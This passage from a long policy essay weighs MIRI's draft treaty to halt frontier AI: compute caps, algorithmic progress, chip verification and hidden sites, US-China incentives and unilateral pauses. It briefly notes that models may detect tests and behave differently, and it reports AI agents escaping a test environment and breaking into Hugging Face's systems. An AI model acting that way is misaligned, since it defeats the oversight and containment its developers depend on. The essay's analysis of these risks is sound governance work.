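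However, AI may already have pushed progress above the historical rate. The evaluation group METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to interpret it. If methods alone began to improve at twice the old pace, the sixfold gain would become 36-fold and the gap would close in about 1.3 years.

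The draft allows people to use the original Claude models, so the treaty would not fail on the day the gap closed. From then on, though, an approved training run could produce something better than those models, and the cap would no longer hold AI at its 2026 level.

Governments could keep lowering the cap to match, but at sixfold a year they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² within 2.6 years, and by then a small undeclared cluster could break it in a week. Scher and colleagues calculated that at threefold a year, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch would also shrink by a factor of three each year. The draft's limit of 16 chips would become about five after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third. They concluded that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they thought monitoring those would be wrong even if it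 were possible.

Anthropic has met a milder version of this problem. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the company's disclosure that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. In it, co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

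A limit that measured the model instead of the training run would not loosen as training methods became more efficient, though developers would reach it sooner. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned of drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. It also can't be used against a hidden project, because testing a model requires access to it.

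### Could governments stop the research?

The draft therefore has to restrict research as well as computing power, and the restrictions would have to work very well. Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. For a hundredfold gap to last that long, governments would have to hold the average yearly gain below about 17% (1.166³⁰ is roughly 100). On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a tenth of the sixfold pace. Cutting progress to 1.5-fold a year would be a remarkable achievement but would protect the cap for only about eleven years.

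Algorithmic progress also includes sudden jumps that a steady average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would immediately shrink a hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold, and inspectors would have little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that the cap would never apply to it.

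The discussion of Anthropic's disclosure shows the risk of omitting a research ban. backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on monitoring computers, such as a proposal called Plan A. As backslashN described it, Plan A would let developers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than Plan A's designers assumed, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers had expected and that the pause could not last as long. MIRI's draft has the same weakness, but it would at least ban publishing the methods that make it worse.

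The research ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check, because a researcher with a new idea may leave no physical trace, unlike a large cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far more than any government could interview.

The limits on computing power would make the research ban more effective. If many methods help only in large training runs, as Davidson suggests, researchers need large runs to find out which ones work. A secret group with sixteen chips could write down a promising idea but could not tell how it would perform at a thousand times the scale. A research ban backed by these limits would probably slow progress a great deal, though nobody has evidence that it could cut the pace by nine-tenths for decades.

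AI that can do research weakens this reply. The draft would leave existing models running, which seemed fairly safe in August 2025 because they were not obviously good at research. METR's findings suggest that this was already changing at Anthropic by October 2026. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would need to tell whether a permitted model was helping a hospital or inventing a better training method, and Scher and colleagues did not know how hard that would be.

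MIRI has turned the spread of capability from something nobody could do anything about into something governments could delay. The length of the delay depends mostly on the research ban. The cap alone would delay the spread by a few years. A moderately effective ban might extend that to a decade, which is still less time than MIRI thinks people need.

### What could inspectors miss?

Inspectors would be good at finding large data centres, so a government that wanted to cheat would build small ones. A site with 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might not find, could exceed the cap in 12 days. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so with the methods of 2026 a single hidden site would be slow to catch up with the frontier.

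Ten such sites working together could reach 10²⁶ in just under four months. Slow connections between distant sites would lengthen that time, and better methods for distributed training would shorten it. The draft therefore bans research on such methods, but this makes the security of the chip inspections depend on the research ban as well.

A cheating government might not need to divert any chips from declared sites. Scher and colleagues' lower estimate is that smugglers had brought 100,000 H100s into China by 2025. If officials found nine out of ten, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for all ten hidden sites. This calculation assumes that officials really search for the chips, but a government running a secret project would not search for its own, and foreign inspectors could not enter without its consent.

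Hiding a project for years is harder than hiding it for a day, though. If each of five sites had an independent 20% chance of discovery each year, the probability that none would be found in three years would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. Whistleblowers would make discovery even more likely. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A government that had learned to hide one site inside a military base could probably hide the other four in the same way, and Scher and colleagues admit that such bases may be closed to foreign intelligence.

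Researchers outside MIRI have studied an easier form of checking. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record everything they do with their chips. For each job, the record would include the number of chip-hours and details such as who ran the job and which model and data they used. Auditors could then work out how much of a company's computing power went into making AI more capable. In one of their examples, a company that agreed to slow down would cut this share from 66% to 20%. (Larsen is not a complete outsider, since he commented on a draft of MIRI's treaty.)

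Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but much less reassuring for a ban. If 6% of the work on 100,000 H100s went unexplained, that would equal the work of 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days. MIRI's inspectors would need either far greater accuracy or some physical restriction, such as slow connections between chips, that made training difficult. They also could not find an undeclared site through an audit that starts from a company's own records.

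People generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside their treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard a halt with as many failures would be a disaster.

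The draft deals well with cheating by companies and by anyone else who needs a very large data centre. It reduces the danger from smaller sites by making them slow and risky to run. MIRI accepts the danger from a determined state, which is also where its case for acting early is strongest. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and a treaty would be much easier to verify if it took effect before any were built.

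### Would the United States and China join?

In 2008, Yudkowsky called a halt impossible because it would require unanimity. The draft mostly removes that requirement, provided that the two leading AI powers agree and pressure the rest. Confronting a nuclear-armed state could still be dangerous, but a small country could no longer wreck the agreement just by refusing to sign.

That leaves the United States and China, which MIRI thinks could join a halt purely in self-defence if each believed that a superintelligence built anywhere might kill its own people.

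How strong that belief must be depends on what each government thinks it could win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values being the only one with an obedient superintelligence at +10, its rival being the only one with one at −10, and extinction at −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both halt, nobody gains or loses. The table shows the average result for the government making the choice, given how likely it thinks superintelligence is to kill everyone.

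| Its choice | Rival halts, 5% risk | Rival races, 5% risk | Rival halts, 20% risk | Rival races, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −14.5 | 0 | −28 |
| Race | +4.5 | −5 | −12 | −20 |

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would have a reason to cheat on any treaty it signed. At 20%, it would rather halt if its rival halts, so it would have no reason to cheat on a rival that complied. It would still race if it thought the rival was racing, because in this example stopping alone would not prevent the catastrophe.

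The incentive to cheat disappears once the estimated risk passes one in eleven, or about 9%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments, and with these numbers it is just enough. But if a government valued winning at 20 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 17%. Leaders who expected AI to determine who dominates the next century might value winning far more than that.

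The example suggests that MIRI has to change minds in both governments and then give each good evidence about the other. Inspections can help only with the evidence, so they would be of little use if both governments thought the risk was 5%.

MIRI has tried to show that China might be willing to accept a halt. In a memo on Chinese statements, updated in October 2026, it collects remarks by the government and prominent figures and concludes that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry has also expressed willingness to keep talking to Washington about AI. These statements are evidence against the common American argument that China will never discuss limits, but they are weak evidence that it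 would accept a halt, because a government can favour international rules on AI while building the most capable AI it can.

Recent evidence from China is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threatened human survival. One specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. jacquesthibs also had the impression that Chinese AI companies were beginning to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That belief would be especially bad for MIRI's proposal, because companies that held it would see much to gain from racing and little danger in it.

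Beijing also has reason to doubt Americans' motives for wanting limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown but also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), China's foreign ministry dismissed the slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the rules.

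MIRI's draft would give China the same veto as the United States. China should find these terms easier to accept than a plan to slow it down while the United States races ahead.

Winning support for them is harder in Washington. Lee reports that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and that after meeting Xi Jinping he still intended to outpace China. The two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. In November Trump spoke vaguely of "joint guardrails". Americans who distrust Beijing would add that China might sign a halt, use the inspections to learn how American companies work, and keep developing AI in secret.

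Governments that distrust each other can still negotiate. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials favour talks on AI safety partly because they would show Washington how far China has got and where it is vulnerable. Governments with such motives could start the exchange of information that MIRI's staged plan requires. But this is an argument for talking to a rival, and someone who accepts it may want the information in order to beat that rival.

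MIRI has largely answered the old objection that one small country could prevent a halt, but not the objection that rival great powers will refuse to stop. It accepts that they currently would refuse, and its proposal depends on their becoming frightened enough to change their minds. The defensive argument shows why a frightened government might keep a treaty, but gives little reason to expect either government to become frightened in time.

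### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Some critics of pauses worry about an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up while large training runs are illegal. If the ban ended, the first developer to use all of it at once might produce a model far more capable than any before it, and people would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the halt stops. Suppose a five-year halt banned only large training runs, while methods improved threefold a year and the stock of chips doubled every year. Developers would end up with nearly 8,000 times (3⁵ × 2⁵) as much effective computing power as when the halt began. If governments also limited improvement in methods to 1.2-fold a year and let factories make only enough chips to replace old ones, developers would have about 2.5 times as much.

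Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes the means for the second kind of halt. Besides banning research, it lets its Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. They propose the limit to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty, but it would also reduce the overhang when the halt ended as planned. The conditions they suggest for lifting the halt include years of demonstrated success in alignment and a single, cautious project under international monitoring. The project's managers could raise the cap in small steps, testing each model before they trained the next.

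A jump would not necessarily leave people worse off than if they had never halted. Developers would probably have made at least as much progress in the same five years without a halt, since they learn from the large models they train. The halt would delay the most dangerous system, but it could also deprive people of some practice with weaker ones. How much that matters depends on the argument over Yudkowsky's dragon. Someone who expects lessons from weak AI to carry over to superintelligence should see this as a serious loss. MIRI expects much less from those lessons and would rather have the extra time.

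The draft deals reasonably well with a halt that ends as planned but poorly with one that collapses, because it leaves existing chips in place. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If the treaty broke down, the United States and China could each start a large training run within hours, and each would know that the other could too. MIRI accepted this risk when it chose not to have the chips destroyed.

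The danger would also grow over time if progress continued despite the research ban. If secret or accidental advances made each computing operation 1.5 times as useful every year, after eleven years each would be about 86 times as useful as when the halt began. If the halt then collapsed, both countries could apply all of those advances to the chips they already had.

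## Why does MIRI back a halt but distrust most other AI regulation?

Officials could start a halt without being able to tell a safe AI from a dangerous one, because they would mainly have to count chips and arithmetic operations. Licences, official tests and companies' own safety policies eventually depend on somebody judging that a particular system is safe, and MIRI doubts that anybody can do this. But unless people want to do without superintelligence forever, a halt must end someday, and whoever ends it will need to be able to make that judgement.

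MIRI still objects that regulators have no technical standard to enforce, and its proposed halt is meant to work without one. Governance researchers such as Carrick Flynn raised a different objection in 2017, that early rules lock in mistakes. They were arguing against fairly modest laws, and the objection applies much more strongly to MIRI's proposal for a worldwide ban with no end date.

### Measuring the training run instead of the model

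If a government required a licence for every new frontier model, its experts would have to judge each model by its behaviour, because nobody can interpret the numbers that training produces. A model that behaved well might be safe, but it might also have a dangerous ability that the tests failed to bring out, or it might have detected the test and behaved differently than it would elsewhere.

Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty's cap would check only whether a training run had used more than 10²⁴ operations. Nuclear inspectors rely on similar measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can account for the plutonium without predicting whether any government would use a bomb.

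Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, distinguishes two abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. "Risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast danger, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. MIRI wants governments to use restraint now because risk evaluation is so poor.

The draft treaty still requires some safety judgements. Somebody had to decide that a cap of 10²⁴ operations was low enough, and inspectors would have to decide which training methods to approve and which medical models to exempt. But these judgements can be rough, because governments could raise a cap that proved too low, and people would go without some useful AI only until then. If a licensing office approved the wrong superintelligence, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

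This argument is more convincing the more likely catastrophe seems. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would think a rule that mostly forbids harmless models is a bad one.

### What tests and company policies can show

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart set out MIRI's view of testing in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). Testers can confirm that a model has an ability by seeing the model use it, but if they don't see it, they may only have lacked the right methods or enough time. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably forecast what later models will do, or show that an AI acting on its own is safe. They still thought testing was valuable, particularly for finding out whether people could misuse a model, but not as the main way of keeping people safe.

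Scher made a similar argument about today's much more capable models in a 2026 comment giving his personal opinion. He asked readers to consider the claim that a strong team could get the best of these models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the computing power used for a model's initial training. He thought most people worried about AI risk would call this false, but he knew of no way to disprove it. Getting the most out of a model can take new prompts, extra tools, further training and methods nobody has invented yet. Developers rarely make the effort because a better model arrives within months. Scher thought the last models people had fully explored were the BERT family, language models from 2018 that thousands of researchers worked on for years.

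This problem affects MIRI's treaty as well as licensing. Scher thought it plausible that existing models, which the draft treaty leaves in use, could automate almost all of today's AI research if enough people spent several years trying. A cautious cap protects against ignorance about models that nobody has trained yet, but not about the ones millions of people already have.

A typical company safety policy relies on the same kind of test. The company names abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and checks each new model for them. It promises that if it finds one, it will strengthen its safeguards or pause until the stronger safeguards are ready. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their policies in nine areas. Soares reviewed the requests and the companies' answers. He considered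 most of the requests reasonable but thought independent risk assessments were conspicuously missing. He thought none of the policies were close to adequate, though some were considerably better than others.

A company that writes and applies its own policy also decides when the danger is great enough to stop. Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even if this promise is completely sincere, it protects people only if his company recognises the danger in time. Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's statement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees with its optimism. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not think anyone is just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

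Government experts would not necessarily do better. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, told Reed (2026) in a June interview that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but he thought nobody had a strong argument that they would. A licensing office would therefore have little to check an application against. It could reject every company that failed to provide a strong argument, but that would amount to a halt.

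### Partial laws that MIRI can support

MIRI does not oppose every measure short of a halt. In November 2025 its governance team called a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe. The bill would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Eleven days later the team published its draft treaty. It could consistently support both, because tests can reveal that a model is dangerous even if they cannot prove one safe, and a government with its own testers might notice the danger sooner. In the autumn of 2026 Scher wrote a statement on policies for dealing with superintelligence, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. In it he observes that the danger has only recently become known in the policy world.

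MIRI's argument is strongest against rules that certify a system as safe, and much weaker against rules that make companies disclose what they are doing, since a government can collect information without knowing how to interpret all of it.

Some laws fall between the two. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one that Illinois passed in 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The auditors will check compliance rather than safety, so a company could follow an inadequate plan and still get an excellent report. The audit would be useful to somebody who understood this, but politicians and customers might easily take it as proof that the company's AI was safe.

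Thiergart wanted MIRI itself to work on the missing standard. In her dissent from the 2024 strategy, she called it a priority for the next year or two to work out scientifically how to regulate AI using measurements. She also expected persuading laboratory leaders and scientific advisers to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Her proposal deserves more than a footnote, because MIRI's halt will eventually need such a standard too.

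### What would end a halt?

MIRI has given several conditions for ending a halt. On its website, it calls for stopping AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. In its 2024 strategy update, it asks for both a drastic improvement in what people know and can justifiably believe about AI systems and enough security to keep those systems away from malicious or careless people. Scher and colleagues would wait until development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

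The halt could end at very different times depending on which of these conditions applies. If researchers learned to make an AI that faithfully did what its owner wanted, they would have solved the alignment problem as most people understand it. But a dictator could still use that AI to conquer his neighbours, and a government that feared this could refuse to end the halt under the treaty's broader condition.

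MIRI accepts that officials may have trouble recognising when it is safe to go ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers submit a hundred plans for building a safe superintelligence and only ten would work. If officials approve all ten, and wrongly approve one in ten of the rest, they approve nineteen plans, nine of them fatal. To bring the fatal share of approved plans down to 1%, they could wrongly approve only about one bad plan in 900. Nobody could measure an error rate that small by trying out the plans, because a single bad one would be fatal.

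Officials can make a training cap safer by setting it very low. But if they made the test for ending a halt equally strict, they would reject every plan and the halt would never end.

Politics could push the decision to resume development either way. The United States or China could veto a return even after researchers had solved the technical problem, perhaps because it was comfortable with the existing balance of power. Flynn's worry about premature laws applies most strongly here, because reversing the rule would take the agreement of two rivals instead of one legislature. The draft's review conferences would require governments to discuss the matter but not to agree.

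Governments might also lift a halt too early because they mistook apparent progress in alignment research for real progress. A reader of the strategy update worried about what such apparent progress would do to MIRI's reputation, since most people could not tell whether it was real. During a halt, companies with idle chips and impatient investors would have a strong incentive to present a promising result as the solution. If Yudkowsky is right that society cannot recognise real alignment work, the Council could not judge whether such a claim was true.

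### Making people smarter first

To avoid part of the problem, Soares has proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on improving human intelligence or on whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). The resulting people, much smarter than anyone alive now, would work out how to align AI. According to the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment at all with their present abilities.

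MIRI argues that officials would find it easier to supervise treatments that enhance human intelligence than the development of superintelligence, because the risks are far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. Scientists can test whether a treatment has made somebody better at mathematics, and can stop giving it if it does harm. People also have thousands of years of experience with what humans want and how they behave, but none with superintelligence.

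Even with enhanced researchers, somebody would still have to decide when to end the halt. Ordinary officials would have to trust the researchers' answer without understanding the reasoning, and would struggle to choose if two researchers disagreed. Emulated people might also think much faster than everyone else or copy themselves, which would raise some of the same fears about power as AI does. Soares's plan is more attractive if the enhancement is modest, but modest enhancement might not be enough to solve alignment.

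The plan also needs a great deal of time. When readers discussed MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one compared two prediction markets, which turn people's bets into forecasts. The market on a question Yudkowsky had posed implied that copying minds into computers was the most likely way for AGI to turn out well, but the market on the reader's own question implied that this was very unlikely to happen before AGI. The reader therefore wanted to start building the research field at once, so that trained people would be ready to use a pause well. An indefinite halt would leave time to build the field from nothing, but the reader tentatively thought a short or fragile halt was more likely, and that would not leave enough time.

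### Could the stop become permanent?

MIRI does not want a permanent ban. It wrote in 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. In his statement to the Senate, Bourgon described MIRI as hopeful that alignment was solvable in principle. But he thought the research might take generations, in which case many people living today could die before seeing any benefit from a successful halt.

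Some critics think the delay would never end. In November, wolajacy (2026) argued on LessWrong, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, that steadily improving computer hardware and an enormous rise in investment drive AI progress. Because investment depends on momentum and market mood, wolajacy wrote, a pause would frighten investors and probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, after which it would be hard to start again. wolajacy considered never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

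Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had made the opposite case earlier that month in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She writes that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as good as its supporters claim. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, people who insist on continuing now are trusting the present generation to decide and denying that right to later ones. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with that from too little, and points out that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident.

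Grace has the better argument about whether a stop would last forever. Even on wolajacy's account, hardware would keep improving after investors left, so building superintelligence would get steadily cheaper until a much smaller group could afford it. MIRI's treaty would hinder this by restricting chip research, but the ban would be permanent in practice only if the treaty held for centuries and no major country changed its mind.

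Grace's argument is less reassuring if a halt lasts fifty years too long. Governments have kept bad policies for decades, and people who die of a disease that AI could have cured gain nothing if their grandchildren resume AI development. MIRI can reasonably answer that this is a smaller loss than extinction, but how much smaller depends on the chance of extinction, which critics dispute.

### The case for asking for less

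The best argument for partial measures starts from the premise that the danger may be enormous. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, says there is a distinct possibility that AI will bring changes at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. It argues that if governments believe this, almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth doing. It recommends steps they can take immediately, such as reporting and transparency requirements, which would make them better at regulating AI without greatly hindering innovation. These steps would also give a government that later decided on a halt some knowledge of the work it was halting.

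Recent accidents strengthen the case for reporting, because governments cannot respond to failures they never hear about. By the time the Institute for Law & AI discussed the subject in August (LawAI, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

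Partial measures also train the people a halt would need. Somebody who spends five years auditing frontier developers in Illinois will know far more about catching a dishonest one than a newly recruited treaty inspector. Modest agreements can also create trust. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, which found that rival AI companies could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency.

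Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence, relies on a similar progression between governments. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, they would rush to make a crude first deal, then develop it into a system that let each government see all of the others' AI research. The first deal would fail MIRI's test of adequacy, but a better one might never be made without it.

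MIRI could hold out for a treaty nobody signs while more limited measures go unsupported. Its insistence on a halt might also help opponents portray any safety law as the first step towards a total ban. MIRI's main answer is that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent extinction, so a law that merely looks like progress could use up the time and political attention needed for one that works.

A draft American bill that asks for far less than MIRI does may still not pass. It would license independent auditors, require frontier developers to hire them and give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Safety advocates could not agree on whether it was strong enough.

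The case for partial measures is strongest for laws that produce information, inspectors or legal powers that a later halt could use. It is weaker for laws that let a company continue once an auditor approves its safety plan, because they can create more confidence than the evidence supports. MIRI could support many more laws of the first kind than its slogan suggests and still demand a halt.

### Should one company stop alone?

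In November 2026, people who broadly agreed about the danger argued over what a company should do while governments were refusing to act. Scott Alexander, a widely read essayist, started the dispute with a post criticising what he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He meant the belief that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals continue, that their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others race ahead.

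In a later reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a global pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. His second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange a pause among themselves. He opposes pressing the more careful side to surrender when both attempts fail.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Alexander divides plans into two groups. His "Plan A" covers any attempt to win a global pause, including but not limited to the AI Futures Project's proposal of that name, and "Plan C" covers what people do without a pause. Alexander thinks a global pause is best but probably will not happen, so in many of the futures where people survive, a careful company reaches superintelligence first. He thinks those futures become less likely if the careful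 companies close and their safety researchers resign.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also accepts that a global pause is best and worth trying for. He agrees that much of the hope may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he disagrees with Alexander about how stopping would affect Plan C. He thinks an extreme version might damage it, but expects, without being sure, that reasonable versions would help it. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

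Irving objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. The aim is to start a wider pause, so the company invites other companies and countries to join and help strengthen the terms. If nobody does, it resumes training.

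Alexander might reply that companies should promise to pause if the others do, but Irving thinks this is not clearly easier to arrange. A company can define its own pause to suit its teams, and everyone can see whether the pause has begun. To keep a conditional promise, it must study ambiguous evidence about its rivals and then act on strategic reasoning, which companies seldom do. But Irving's plan also requires the company to judge whether others have followed before it resumes.

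Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, makes a moral objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He claims only medium confidence in his views and doesn't argue for a particular treaty. Under Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead, pause when AI becomes really dangerous, make one system as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as a cruder American nationalism, since both call for people who believe they are the good side to build the dangerous thing first. He prefers methods that would still make the world better if everyone used them, whereas racing works just as well for people who wrongly believe they are good.

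Alexander answered with the example of Ukraine. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying it. Ben Pace, who finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, instead imagined a drug cartel preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asked whether the government, if it defeats the cartel, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

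Which comparison fits better depends on whether a careful company could make a superintelligence safe during a race. Ukraine's army can protect Ukraine by winning, but a company that wins the race and cannot align its AI kills everyone, even if it means well. The moral dispute therefore depends partly on a technical judgement that regulators cannot yet make.

People can agree about a global pause and still disagree about whether careful companies should stop alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let q be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of survival with one, and c the chance of survival without one. The overall chance of survival is qa + (1 − q)c. Suppose q is 10% and a is 80%, and that careful companies stopping alone would raise q to 12% but reduce c by a twentieth of its value. Someone who puts c at 40% should oppose stopping, because the overall chance would fall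 from 44% to 43%, but someone who puts c at 2% should support it, because the overall chance would rise from 9.8% to 11.3%. If Mowshowitz is right that a reasonable pause would not reduce c at all, both should support stopping.

MIRI's view of alignment is close to that of the person who starts at 2%, so it would lose little if Plan C became less likely to work. But its argument about how AI spreads implies that one company's pause by itself would gain very little time, so almost all of the benefit would have to come from persuading others to join.

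Lifland would use a national pause in the same way. He and his colleagues want AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown, along the lines of Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might need only about six months to catch up, so the negotiators would have to work quickly. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the technology first.

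## Was the earlier pessimism a mistake, and what did it cost?

For most of the 2010s MIRI had good reason to expect governments to ignore it, but it should still have had a plan ready in case they listened. Its defenders say that hardly anyone would have paid attention before ChatGPT. Critics answer that MIRI never asked governments for a halt and so couldn't know. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, blames MIRI's overconfidence, first in its own research and now in its view that alignment is out of reach.

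### Would anyone have listened before ChatGPT?

*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a reader's post on LessWrong, asked why people who had worried about AI for some twenty years had no slogans, trained spokespeople or policy advocates ready when the public finally took an interest. The replies include a good defence of the delay. The field had been tiny until the year before, and most of its technical researchers had no particular talent for talking to the public. For fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and nothing suggested that this would change so abruptly. Some people suited to public work were already doing it, such as Rob Miles, who had made educational videos about AI risk since 2017.

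The same defender argued that any policy plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. This argument is strong for the early 2010s, because MIRI's 2025 draft treaty works by counting specialised chips in large data centres, which AI researchers in 2013 mostly didn't use.

An early campaign might also have gone badly. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critical essay on the movement, describes how its members gave up the name "AI safety" to avoid a public fight over it and switched to "AI alignment", which outsiders then took over too.

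But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, wrote in the same discussion that he had seen the change in mood coming in 2022. He expected Google to start treating AI as a threat to its search engine once language models scored well enough on a standard test. Before ChatGPT came out, he also noticed at a rich person's party that well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work that year to write for wider audiences, and held one finished paper for months to release it after GPT-4.

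Another researcher in the discussion had also expected alignment to become a mainstream topic, but gradually, with the field asking for a little more as it convinced more people. The researcher would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if they had foreseen the jump.

MIRI's delay is hardest to defend in 2021 and 2022. It had given up on its main research programme and still had millions of dollars a year to spend while it looked for another plan. By then developers were training their largest models on big clusters of specialised chips, so a few people could usefully have started work on a treaty, even if they doubted that governments would sign, while their colleagues kept looking for a technical solution.

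MIRI published its draft treaty almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Inspectors would have had fewer chips to find in 2023, but Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt even in mid-2025. The delay left MIRI with less preparation and practice, but there is no good evidence that it prevented a treaty.

### A forecast that nobody tested

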